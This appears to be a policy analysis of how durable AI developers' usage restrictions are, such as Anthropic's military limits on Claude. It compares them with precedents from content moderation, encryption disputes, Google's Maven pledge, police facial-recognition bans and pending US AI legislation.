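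Civil liberties groups warned that people could use the 48-hour deadline to get lawful posts removed, since platforms under time pressure tend to delete posts before checking them. Trump told Congress that he intended to use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platforms' duties, so a partisan commission could still apply the law unevenly. Platforms have had to comply only since May 2026, which is too recent to judge whether the law will remain effective.

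### How far this applies to AI models

Meta can rewrite its rules without a customer's consent, just as an AI developer can rewrite its published usage policy. A hostile government can also threaten both kinds of company through powers unrelated to the rules. For Meta, these included Section 230 and an antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission had brought in 2020, which was due for trial in April 2025.

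The comparison is weaker for a restriction in a military contract. Content rules limit what millions of users can say, so free-speech objections apply to them directly. A ban on using a model for mass surveillance doesn't silence anyone, so politicians who call it censorship would have to explain whose speech it suppresses, although they can call it "woke" without such an explanation.

The public may also judge AI restrictions by their purpose. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about moderating the output of AI systems. In both countries, people supported measures for accuracy and safety most strongly and were more cautious about correcting bias or promoting social ideals. A developer that justifies a weapons restriction by the model's unreliability is therefore more likely to have public support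 than one that presents it as part of a wider set of values. However, the survey covered what models say, not what governments do with them.

Platforms and AI developers also remove restrictions differently. Meta relaxed its filters for everyone, and outsiders could collect and count the resulting comments. An AI developer can drop a restriction for a single government customer on a classified network, where neither the public nor perhaps the developer can see what follows. Meta could also tighten its filters again when graphic violence increased, as it did in 2025. A developer that has delivered a more permissive model to a customer's own systems may not be able to take it back.

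## Comparison: encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Since the early 1990s, under both Democratic and Republican presidents, American law enforcement agencies have pressed technology companies to keep a way to unscramble their customers' data. Congress has never made this a general requirement. This limit on government access has lasted through several changes of party in the White House, while Meta's rules on immigration and gender did not survive one. In Britain, however, Apple gave up part of the same protection after a single government order.

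### The Clipper chip and export controls

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government listen to them. Under this arrangement, known as key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and release both halves to investigators with legal authority. Nobody had to use the chip, but the government promised to buy so many Clipper devices that the rest of the market might follow, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). FBI documents described in EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* show that the Bureau thought such encryption would have to be compulsory.

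The plan divided the Democrats. Vice President Al Gore championed it, while Senators Patrick Leahy and John Kerry opposed it. Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose a code the government held the keys to. Republican Senators Conrad Burns and John Ashcroft fought later versions. Burns objected to government mandates on business, and Ashcroft called the power to listen in "Orwellian". Opponents in each party could therefore use arguments their own voters already accepted. A CNN/Time poll in March 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

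Companies were less united. AT&T agreed to put the Clipper chip in its new encrypted phone, although the company belonged to a trade group that criticised the plan. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could use the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access.

Exporters generally couldn't get a licence for encryption with keys longer than 40 bits. In October 1996 Gore offered to allow 56-bit exports for two years by companies that committed to key recovery, a version of escrow in which private firms would hold the keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and the alliance grew to more than fifty companies.

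The administration dropped key escrow around the end of 1997 and lifted nearly all controls on exporting retail encryption in September 1999. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from government, industry, academia and privacy groups about why escrow failed. Most gave the greatest weight to the industry's argument that foreign customers would not buy American products that the American government could open. Blaze's discovery probably mattered less, since the policy outlived it by about three years.

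The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and some had reputations to defend. But Stewart Baker, who had been the National Security Agency's chief lawyer and was on the losing side, also credited the combination of industry and privacy groups. He added that nobody had looked closely at whether the argument about foreign sales was true.

### Apple and the FBI

In September 2014 Apple announced that it would encrypt iPhones by default, and Google announced the same for Android a few days later. FBI Director James Comey complained that this would let people "place themselves beyond the law". But in June 2015 the House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly to deny funds for any government attempt to require a backdoor, according to Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015).

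Eight months later, a federal judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes (WUNC, 2016). The FBI wanted Apple to write software without that protection, so that a computer could try every possible passcode, of which there are only 10,000 if the passcode has four digits. Apple refused, arguing that the government would demand the same help in later cases and that the software could endanger other customers.

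President Obama's Justice Department pursued the order, and most politicians who took a position supported it, according to an article on the website of Ted Lieu's office. Supporters included Democratic Senator Dianne Feinstein and Donald Trump, then the leading candidate for the Republican nomination. Trump said he would boycott Apple's products until the company unlocked the phone. Lieu, a Democratic representative, was one of the few who sided with Apple.

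The dispute ended without a final ruling. Jarvis and Martin note that a third party reportedly got the FBI into the phone by exploiting a technical flaw, so the government no longer needed Apple. Apple never wrote the software, but its refusal did not protect that phone.

### Unpopular without being partisan

Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016) describes a telephone survey of 1,002 adults from the week after the order. Republicans (56%) and Democrats (55%) were almost equally likely to say that Apple should unlock the phone. An online poll by Reuters and Ipsos (2016) from nearly the same days found that more people sided with Apple than against it. It also found a wider party gap, as the Lincoln Daily News reported. Chew (2016), in *A New Poll Shows the Apple-Government Fight Has Split America*, and Gruber (2016) reported two polls from March.

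| Poll | Sided with Apple | Sided against Apple | Democrats with Apple | Republicans with Apple | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 38% | 51% | 37% | 32% | 5 |
| Reuters and Ipsos | 46% | 35% | 54% | 37% | 17 |
| NBC News and The Wall Street Journal | 47% | 42% | Not reported | Not reported | |
| CBS News and The New York Times | 45% | 50% | Not reported | Not reported | |

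Question wording probably explains much of the difference between the first two polls. Pew Research Center gave respondents one argument from each side, while Ipsos gave only Apple's reasons, including the danger of hackers. Support for Apple was higher in the Ipsos poll than in Pew's, by 17 points among Democrats and 5 points among Republicans, so Apple's arguments may have appealed more to Democrats. The polls also used different samples and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. Techdirt's *The Way You Ask The Questions Matters* (2016) objected that both polls misdescribed the order, because Apple could not simply "unlock" the phone and would have had to write new software.

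The near-tie between the parties also leaves out independents who lean towards a party. Republican leaners wanted Apple to unlock the phone by 58% to 32%, while Democratic leaners opposed it by 55% to 34%. With leaners included in proportion to their share of the sample, about 57% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats favoured unlocking. That gap of about 10 points is still far smaller than the 64-point gap Change Research found when it asked about Anthropic and Hegseth.

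A restriction's popularity is a poor guide to its party gap. Suppose two parties have equal numbers of voters. If 35% of each party supports a restriction, it is unpopular but not partisan. If 78% of one party and 14% of the other support it, as in the Change Research poll, its overall support is 46%. The second restriction is more popular, but it is in danger whenever the party that opposes it wins an election. Neither party can gain much by attacking the other over the first restriction, and a politician can defend it without breaking with his own party.

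An unpopular restriction can still be removed if both parties agree to remove it. During Trump's first term, some law enforcement officials asked Congress to ban encryption that companies could not open even with a warrant. ITIF (2020) called the proposal extreme and unjustified. Congress did not pass such a ban.

### The UK order

British ministers already had the legal power the FBI lacked. The Investigatory Powers Act, which a Conservative government passed in 2016, lets them issue a "technical capability notice", an order requiring a company to keep the ability to help with investigations. A Labour government used such a notice against Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to iCloud backups, photos and other data on the customer's devices.

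The press revealed the order in February 2025. Privacy groups challenged it in court, and American politicians of both parties objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then Trump's Director of National Intelligence, expressed "grave concern" to Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Representative Andy Biggs, a Republican. Trump compared the demand to something one hears about with China (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*), though in 2016 he had supported a similar demand from the US government. People's views on access apparently depend partly on whether their own government or a foreign one wants it.

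Apple responded by withdrawing the setting from British customers rather than building a way around it. New customers in Britain have to use the standard protection, for which Apple holds the keys and can answer legal requests. Apple can therefore still say that it has "never built a backdoor or master key", but its restriction does not protect these customers, because the British government can obtain their backups through Apple.

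Customers who had already turned the setting on have to turn it off themselves, because their devices hold the keys. Apple said it would give them time to do so, but it had still not set a deadline in November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

*Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Britain gave up its first notice under American pressure, then issued another covering only British users. Apple challenged that one too. On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026), three judges rejected the government's claim that merely confirming that the notice exists would damage national security. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027.

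After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that such decisions did not belong "in the boardrooms of technology companies". Hegseth made much the same complaint about Anthropic, although he and the Labour government share little politically. Evidently, officials of any party can resent a company's limits on what they can do.

### A limit in the design and a limit in a policy

When a company holds the key to a customer's data, it can answer a court order by decrypting the files and handing them over. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company cannot produce a readable copy. Apple's Advanced Data Protection applies the same idea to backups.

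1. The customer's device creates the key and keeps it.
2. The company's servers receive only scrambled data.
3. If a court orders the company to hand over the data, it can supply only the scrambled version.
4. To supply a readable version in future, its engineers must change the product, for example by making each device send the company a copy of its key.
5. The company must test and release the new version, and customers must install it.

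Every customer who installs the weaker version loses protection, including people whom nobody is investigating. Outside researchers may also notice the change.

Lifting a restriction in a usage policy requires none of this work. If Anthropic had accepted the Department's terms in February 2026, the same copy of Claude could have started on the previously forbidden tasks the same day.

Kehl and colleagues explain that under a 1994 American wiretapping law, a telephone company has to decrypt a customer's call only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A company can therefore avoid this duty by designing a service it cannot decrypt. By contrast, the Washington appeals court counted the restrictions Anthropic built into Claude as evidence of a security risk.

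An encryption system's design can still leave the company a choice about whether to help investigators. Apple did not have the San Bernardino attacker's passcode, but it could have written the software that the FBI wanted. The protection therefore depended partly on Apple's willingness to fight the court order.

The AI restriction most like end-to-end encryption is a missing ability, such as a model's inability to process images. Trained refusals come next, although a user can sometimes overcome them with words alone, which cannot extract a phone's encryption key. Limits that depend on the developer's own cloud and classifiers are less similar, and purely contractual ones, like Anthropic's two military restrictions, are the least similar.

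Unlike encryption, even a well-designed AI restriction may require the company to watch its customer closely, which is what an intelligence agency would least like a supplier to do. With encryption, a company can't hand over its customers' messages because it can't read them. But an AI developer that can't see how a customer uses its model can't tell whether the customer is keeping its promises, as Anthropic found with the Department.

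### What competitors did

Competition helped encryption after 2014. Google matched Apple's default within days, and Chew reports that Google and Facebook supported Apple against the FBI in 2016. Neither had much to gain from offering the FBI easier access, because the Bureau was a tiny part of the market for phones and social networks. In the Claude dispute, by contrast, rivals hoped to win the customer that was demanding the change.

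The export controls of the 1990s are a closer parallel. The whole industry wanted the government's permission to export strong encryption, and more than fifty companies joined an alliance to build the key recovery systems the government asked for. It is unclear how many intended to build them. Jim Bidzos, who led the encryption company RSA Data Security, belonged to the alliance but wrote in The New York Times that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's lives.

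Companies such as Cellebrite also sell tools that let police into locked phones without any change to Apple's products. This takes some pressure off Apple, because investigators have another way to get the data. But police generally need the phone in their hands, and Apple can fix the flaws these tools exploit. A government that wants to avoid Anthropic's restrictions can buy a competing model instead of looking for a flaw in Claude.

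Companies can also drop protections without losing a public fight. Meta removed end-to-end encryption from Instagram's private messages from 8 May 2026, and Agenciafe's *Instagram ya no tiene el cifrado de extremo a extremo* (2026) confirmed the change in June. Lovejoy (2026), in *Instagram encryption U-turn leaves us all more vulnerable*, criticised the reversal as a loss of security for everyone. Meta's official reason was that very few people used the feature. According to Wicho (2026), in *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado*, it had been off by default and unavailable in many places, so Meta was partly responsible for the low use. Wicho thought the decision looked more like a surrender, but low use is enough to explain why Meta could drop the feature easily. Apple would find it much harder to remove encryption that every iPhone owner already relies on.

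### Why the American limits lasted

The clearest difference between Apple's experiences in Britain and the United States is legal. British ministers could use an existing statute, while American officials would have needed a new one from Congress or a favourable ruling on an old one. Britain is also a much smaller market, so withdrawing Advanced Data Protection there hurt Apple's business less than withdrawing it at home would have. The feature had the same technical design in both countries, so the design can't explain why only British customers lost the feature. A party label can't explain it either, because British governments of both main parties have defended the power that ministers used against Apple.

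The Clinton, Obama and first Trump administrations all sought access to encrypted data, so the government's interest did not depend on which party held office. Legislators from both parties resisted, which helped keep American law unchanged. Congress also failed to pass the bills in the 1990s that would have freed encryption from most controls. Deadlock in Congress favoured companies whenever the government needed a new law. It would help Anthropic less, because the Department can refuse to buy Claude without going to Congress.

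Customer demand explains the 1990s better than it explains 2016. Jarvis and Martin cite a 1998 report in which a presidential advisory committee found that many business customers would not buy software without encryption. Individuals cared less, and in the Pew Research Center survey, 47% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to unlock the attacker's phone and 43% did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Apple was evidently not just following its customers' wishes, though it may have worried about buyers abroad.

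Security agencies' support for encryption came too late to explain most of this history. In 2024, investigators found that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American telephone companies. That December, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FBI continued to favour encryption that companies could open for a court. Still, a future administration that attacks encryption will have to explain why its own officials should rely on it. An AI company's ban on mass surveillance offers the Pentagon no comparable benefit.

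The government may also have fought less hard in public because it found other ways to read encrypted data. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a secret programme, under way since about 2000, to break or weaken commonly used encryption. Jarvis and Martin think the National Security Agency may have invested more in such methods because it had lost the public argument over key escrow. If so, the American limits lasted partly because they blocked less government access than their defenders believed.

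## Comparison: earlier military and police contracts

Neither Meta nor Apple lost a government contract over its content rules or encryption. Between 2018 and 2025, Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each adopted or enforced limits on what they would supply to the military or police, mostly after protests by staff or the public. These limits are closer to Anthropic's, and most are old enough to have faced a change of party in the White House, new competitors and much better AI.

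### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017, Google signed a contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018, about 4,000 employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) quotes their letter: "Google should not be in the business of war." By June more than 4,600 had signed and at least 13 had resigned, according to Firstpost. Executives replied that the tools did non-offensive work and would help save lives. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, then told staff the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

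Google published AI principles on 7 June 2018, within a week of Greene's announcement. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, linked them to the months of argument over Maven. Google promised not to build weapons, or anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone do so. It also ruled out tools for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

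The pledge left Google a lot of discretion. Software that labels vehicles for a human analyst isn't a weapon, but someone may fire on what it labels, so it isn't clear that the pledge would have ruled out Maven. Google also announced a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

Google's departure did not stop Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that the military kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended. Another company maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon took Google's place, and Palantir built the platform that became Maven Smart System. By May 2025, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion and the platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users, according to CSIS's *What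 Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Google stayed out of the business of war for several years, as some employees had wanted, but its departure at most delayed the military's use of such software.

One member of the Maven team blamed the delay caused by Google's resistance for a US drone strike that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. He argued that Maven's software would otherwise have been on the drone's camera feed. Nobody can test that claim, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, but an accurate system could plausibly prevent some such mistakes.

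### Why Google dropped the pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles that omitted its earlier pledge on weapons and surveillance, Fortune (2025) reported. The pledge had lasted about 6.7 years.

Google's *Responsible AI* gives the company's reasons. Google wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks for companies to follow. It also described a global competition for AI leadership. It thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check that benefits substantially outweighed risks. Both ideas were in the 2018 list of exclusions, but Google removed the list's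 two specific bans.

Google dropped the pledge 15 days after Trump returned to office and four weeks after Meta rewrote its rules, which suggests politics played a part. But a Republican president was not enough to end the pledge, since Google had made it during Trump's first term and kept it for the remaining two and a half years. The Pentagon's interest did not depend on party either. It expanded Maven under Trump and Biden, and made it a permanent budgeted programme after Trump's return.

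Competition had changed more. Google had lost one drone contract by refusing in 2018, but by 2025 a direct rival to its main AI product was entering military work. Palantir and Anthropic had announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. Google's explanation mentions competition between countries but not between companies, though commercial competition seems at least as likely a motive.

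Staff had also lost influence. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven partly attributes this to layoffs across the industry, which weakened workers' bargaining position. The former employee also says that Google made organising harder after Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The 2026 letter against Google's classified agreement drew about 1,000 signatures, less than a quarter of the 2018 total. Some of that fall may be due to the agreement's secrecy, since many employees did not know about it.

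The technology also changed, but this explains less than Google implies. Maven's early software was built to analyse drone footage, whereas one language model can serve both an army and a school. Such a model more easily satisfies a ban based on a technology's "principal purpose", because Gemini isn't built mainly to injure people. Google could arguably have signed its 2026 agreement with the pledge still in place, at least for analysis and planning. General-purpose AI was therefore a good reason to rewrite the pledge but a weaker reason to delete it.

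Competition and employees' weaker influence probably explain why Google could drop the pledge, while the election may explain why it did so that winter. Google may still have followed part of the pledge after dropping it. In February 2026, it withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an ethics review, and the 2018 text would probably have forbidden that work.

### Facial recognition for police

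In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Over four days in June, three large companies limited their sales of facial recognition.

IBM acted first, on 8 June. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition and opposed using any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Krishna set no end date. IBM would continue to support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its Rekognition software. Microsoft followed on 11 June, promising not to sell the technology to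 US police until there was strong regulation "grounded in human rights", according to its documentation.

These commitments were more clearly tied to one party than Google's pledge was. Krishna addressed his letter to five Democratic members of Congress, named in ERP Today's *IBM changes face with $70m UK Gov recognition software deal*. Michigan Public (2020) reported that congressional Democrats were trying to limit federal officers' use of facial recognition through their police reform bill. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey of state legislators the following year, Democrats were far more worried than Republicans about police use of AI.

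Even so, two of the three bans were still in force well over a year after Trump's return. Amazon extended its pause "until further notice" in May 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The pause remains in the service terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updated on 11 May 2026. In September 2026, Microsoft's terms still barred US police departments from its Azure facial recognition services, and violations could lead to immediate suspension.

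Neither ban was hard to keep. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2020 that the company had not been selling the technology to police. Pisani reported in May 2021 that most police departments bought from lesser-known firms. British police forces rely mainly on specialist suppliers such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A police department that could buy elsewhere had little reason to fight Amazon, and it could not have excluded Amazon from business with the rest of the government, as the Department of Defense tried to do with Anthropic.

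### What the police bans leave out

Amazon's terms ban police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use the feature in such investigations. For example, a trained person must examine the evidence before acting on a match, and the agency must publicly disclose its use of facial recognition. Amazon evidently expects some agencies to be allowed to use the feature, but the terms don't define a police department.

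This became a dispute when the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a Rekognition project. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether the project involved facial recognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Amazon told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed the ban, that Rekognition had many features besides facial recognition, and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. Critics cited by Biometric Update in October 2025 objected that Amazon had never fully disabled the capability. Both could be right, because a ban on "police departments" may never have covered the FBI, even if the public assumed otherwise in 2020.

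Microsoft's ban has a similar limit. The company's code of conduct for AI services refers to "a state or local police department in the United States", which seems to leave out federal agencies and foreign police, although other rules in the code may still restrict them.

Of these commitments, IBM's is the hardest to describe as having held in practice. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration and policing. Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reported that the platform would offer facial recognition to immigration and law enforcement officials. The notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, lists facial matching for law enforcement as the final stage. The contract runs until June 2028, according to BidStats' *Biometric Matcher Platform and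 associated Services* (2023).

IBM's spokesperson repeated that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. TechSpot found that Krishna's letter had apparently disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022. IBM's defence holds if a system built for one customer isn't "general purpose", but few people who read the letter during the protests would have expected it to allow face matching for police. American party politics is unlikely to explain the sale, since the buyer was a British ministry.

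The two commitments with no end date, Google's and IBM's, therefore fared worse than the two that began as temporary. Microsoft's wording may have helped its ban last. To end the ban now, the company would have to claim that strong regulation had arrived or admit that it was no longer waiting for it. Amazon's ban has lasted without such a condition, so low commercial cost is probably a more important reason.

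### Microsoft's military customers

Staff protests don't always produce a restriction. In 2019, Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a contract to develop augmented reality headsets for the US Army. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies. Microsoft kept the programme until 2025, when it handed the work to Anduril, a defence company.

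That same year, Microsoft did cut off some services to a foreign military. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Israeli forces were using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review nine days later. In late September it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

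Several things made such a narrow cut-off possible:

- Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it did not have to negotiate a new rule during the dispute.
- The services ran in Microsoft's own data centres under separate subscriptions. It could disable some and leave others running, including its cybersecurity work for Israel.
- Microsoft could check the allegations without opening the customer's files. It examined its own financial records, internal documents and messages, which showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services.
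- Journalists had sources outside the company. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft's privacy commitments had kept it from seeing.

Anthropic had the written rule but could not detect or stop a breach on the Department's networks. Microsoft's customer, Israel's defence ministry, also had less power to retaliate than the Department did, because it could not order American agencies to stop buying from Microsoft.

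The cut-off may have done little to stop the surveillance. The Guardian's sources, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said that Unit 8200, the intelligence unit involved, seemed to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. The unit reportedly planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. A company that announces a review before suspending anything gives its customer time to move the data elsewhere, but suspending a military customer based on one newspaper article would also be reckless.

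### How long the limits lasted

The table counts each restriction up to its removal or to the latest date on which the company's terms or statements confirm it.

| Restriction | Origin | Party label at the time | Substitute supplier | Years in force | In name | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Staff revolt, 2018 | Not clear | Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon (for Maven) | 6.7 | Removed in 2025 | Some refusals continue, but Maven never stopped |
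| IBM: no general-purpose facial recognition | Floyd protests, 2020 | Democratic ties | Specialist firms | At least 3 | Survived to 2023 or later | Doubtful since the UK contract |
| Amazon: no face comparison for police investigations | Floyd protests, 2020 | Democratic ties | Specialist firms | At least 5.9 | Survives | Narrow, and police can buy elsewhere |
| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US police | Floyd protests, 2020 | Democratic ties | Specialist firms | At least 6.2 | Survives | Narrow, and police can buy elsewhere |
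| Microsoft: no mass surveillance of civilians | Standard terms, enforced in 2025 after press reports | None evident | Amazon, reportedly | Over 20, by Microsoft's account | Survived to 2025 or later | Cut off one unit, which had apparently moved its data |

The police bans show that a restriction tied to one party can outlast the other party's return to power, but they don't show that party labels are harmless. Google's pledge kept it out of a lucrative, growing military market, while the companies that banned police use gave up a business in which smaller firms already led. If Amazon had been the FBI's only supplier of facial recognition, a Republican administration might have treated its ban very differently.

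Even if both police bans are still in force today, they would have to stay in force until February 2027 to last as long as Google's pledge did.

Five restrictions are too few to estimate how often such limits fail. One of the five disappeared in name. Even if the cases were a random, independent sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true removal rate would run from under 1% to about 72%. The cases are neither random nor independent, because three companies acted in the same week in response to the same killing, and reporters rarely hear about limits that a company drops quietly or never adopts.

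In every case, the customer could also find another supplier. The Pentagon let Google's contract run out and bought from others, and police departments already had other vendors. These cases therefore cannot show what a government does when the company that refuses is the only one able to do the work, as Anthropic was on the military's most sensitive networks until February 2026.

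## Making a restriction harder to remove

The Department of Defense now insists on "any lawful use" terms, so the law is the main limit on what it may do with most of its AI models. If Congress outlawed a particular use, the Department would lose the right to it under every such contract at once. A developer's refusal has the same effect only if its competitors refuse too. A statute is therefore the strongest available way to make a restriction hard to remove. Congress has not yet passed one that covers either of the uses Anthropic refused to allow.

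### What the state laws cover

Three states regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires these reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

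These laws make it harder for a company to drop a safety promise quietly. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They don't cover what a government customer may do with a model, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Anthropic could apparently delete its ban on mass surveillance without breaking any of the three laws.

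A state could extend the disclosure rule to usage restrictions by requiring developers to publish any exception they grant to a government customer. This would reveal when a developer quietly loosens a restriction, although the rule would be hard to apply to classified contracts.

Congress could also override the state laws. After the Senate voted 99–1 against a block on state regulation in 2025, supporters tried to add one to the annual defence bill. Some Republicans resisted, including, according to The Daily Signal, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee. Negotiators dropped the idea shortly before the bill passed, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) wrote in *The NDAA* that someone might try again in the 2027 bill.

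In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported. Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The same article describes Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. None of these is law, and they concern how dangerous a model is and whether a company may release it, so they would do little to make a restriction on a particular customer's use harder to remove.

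In September, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were still preparing another bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people following the bill thought no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027.

### Federal bills on military use

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills that deal directly with the armed forces.

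| Bill | Sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| RAIDA Act | Chris Coons (D), Jack Reed (D) | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons |
| HALO Act | Adam Schiff (D) | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements |
| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin (D) | Bans three military uses of AI |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand (D) | Oversight, plus bans on certain uses |
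| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly (D) | Design and testing rules that keep humans in control |
| WARP Act | Mark Kelly (D), Tom Cotton (R) | Study of how AI affects the people who operate it |

Of the bills listed, only the WARP Act has a Republican sponsor, and it mainly provides for an assessment. Even so, the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted a text that largely follows Coons and Reed's bill, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee put the text into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defence policy bill, and finished the draft on 10 June.

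The Senate draft would ban the three uses in Slotkin's bill:

- AI decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons
- certain kinds of domestic surveillance
- lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment

Slotkin's proposal would let the Secretary of Defense waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, provided the system makes no more errors than a trained human. The Senate draft has no such waiver. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the system keep records of how it selected targets, and that the Department collect reports of failures.

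The last two bans cover much of what Anthropic wanted from the Department, but there are gaps. The Pentagon's own directive leaves the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. The draft adds detail, but the committee also urged the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association found the draft less specific on surveillance than other Democratic proposals. If the final text doesn't mention data bought from brokers, government lawyers may argue that analysing it remains legal. The surveillance ban would also apply only to the Department, so the FBI and the immigration agencies would be free to do the same thing.

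Congress has tightened its oversight of the directive, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. The 2024 act requires the Department to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to it. The 2025 act added annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, and the 2026 act requires notice of each waiver. Legislators will learn when the Department loosens its policy, but they can't stop the change without passing another law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) gives this as the reason for a statute.

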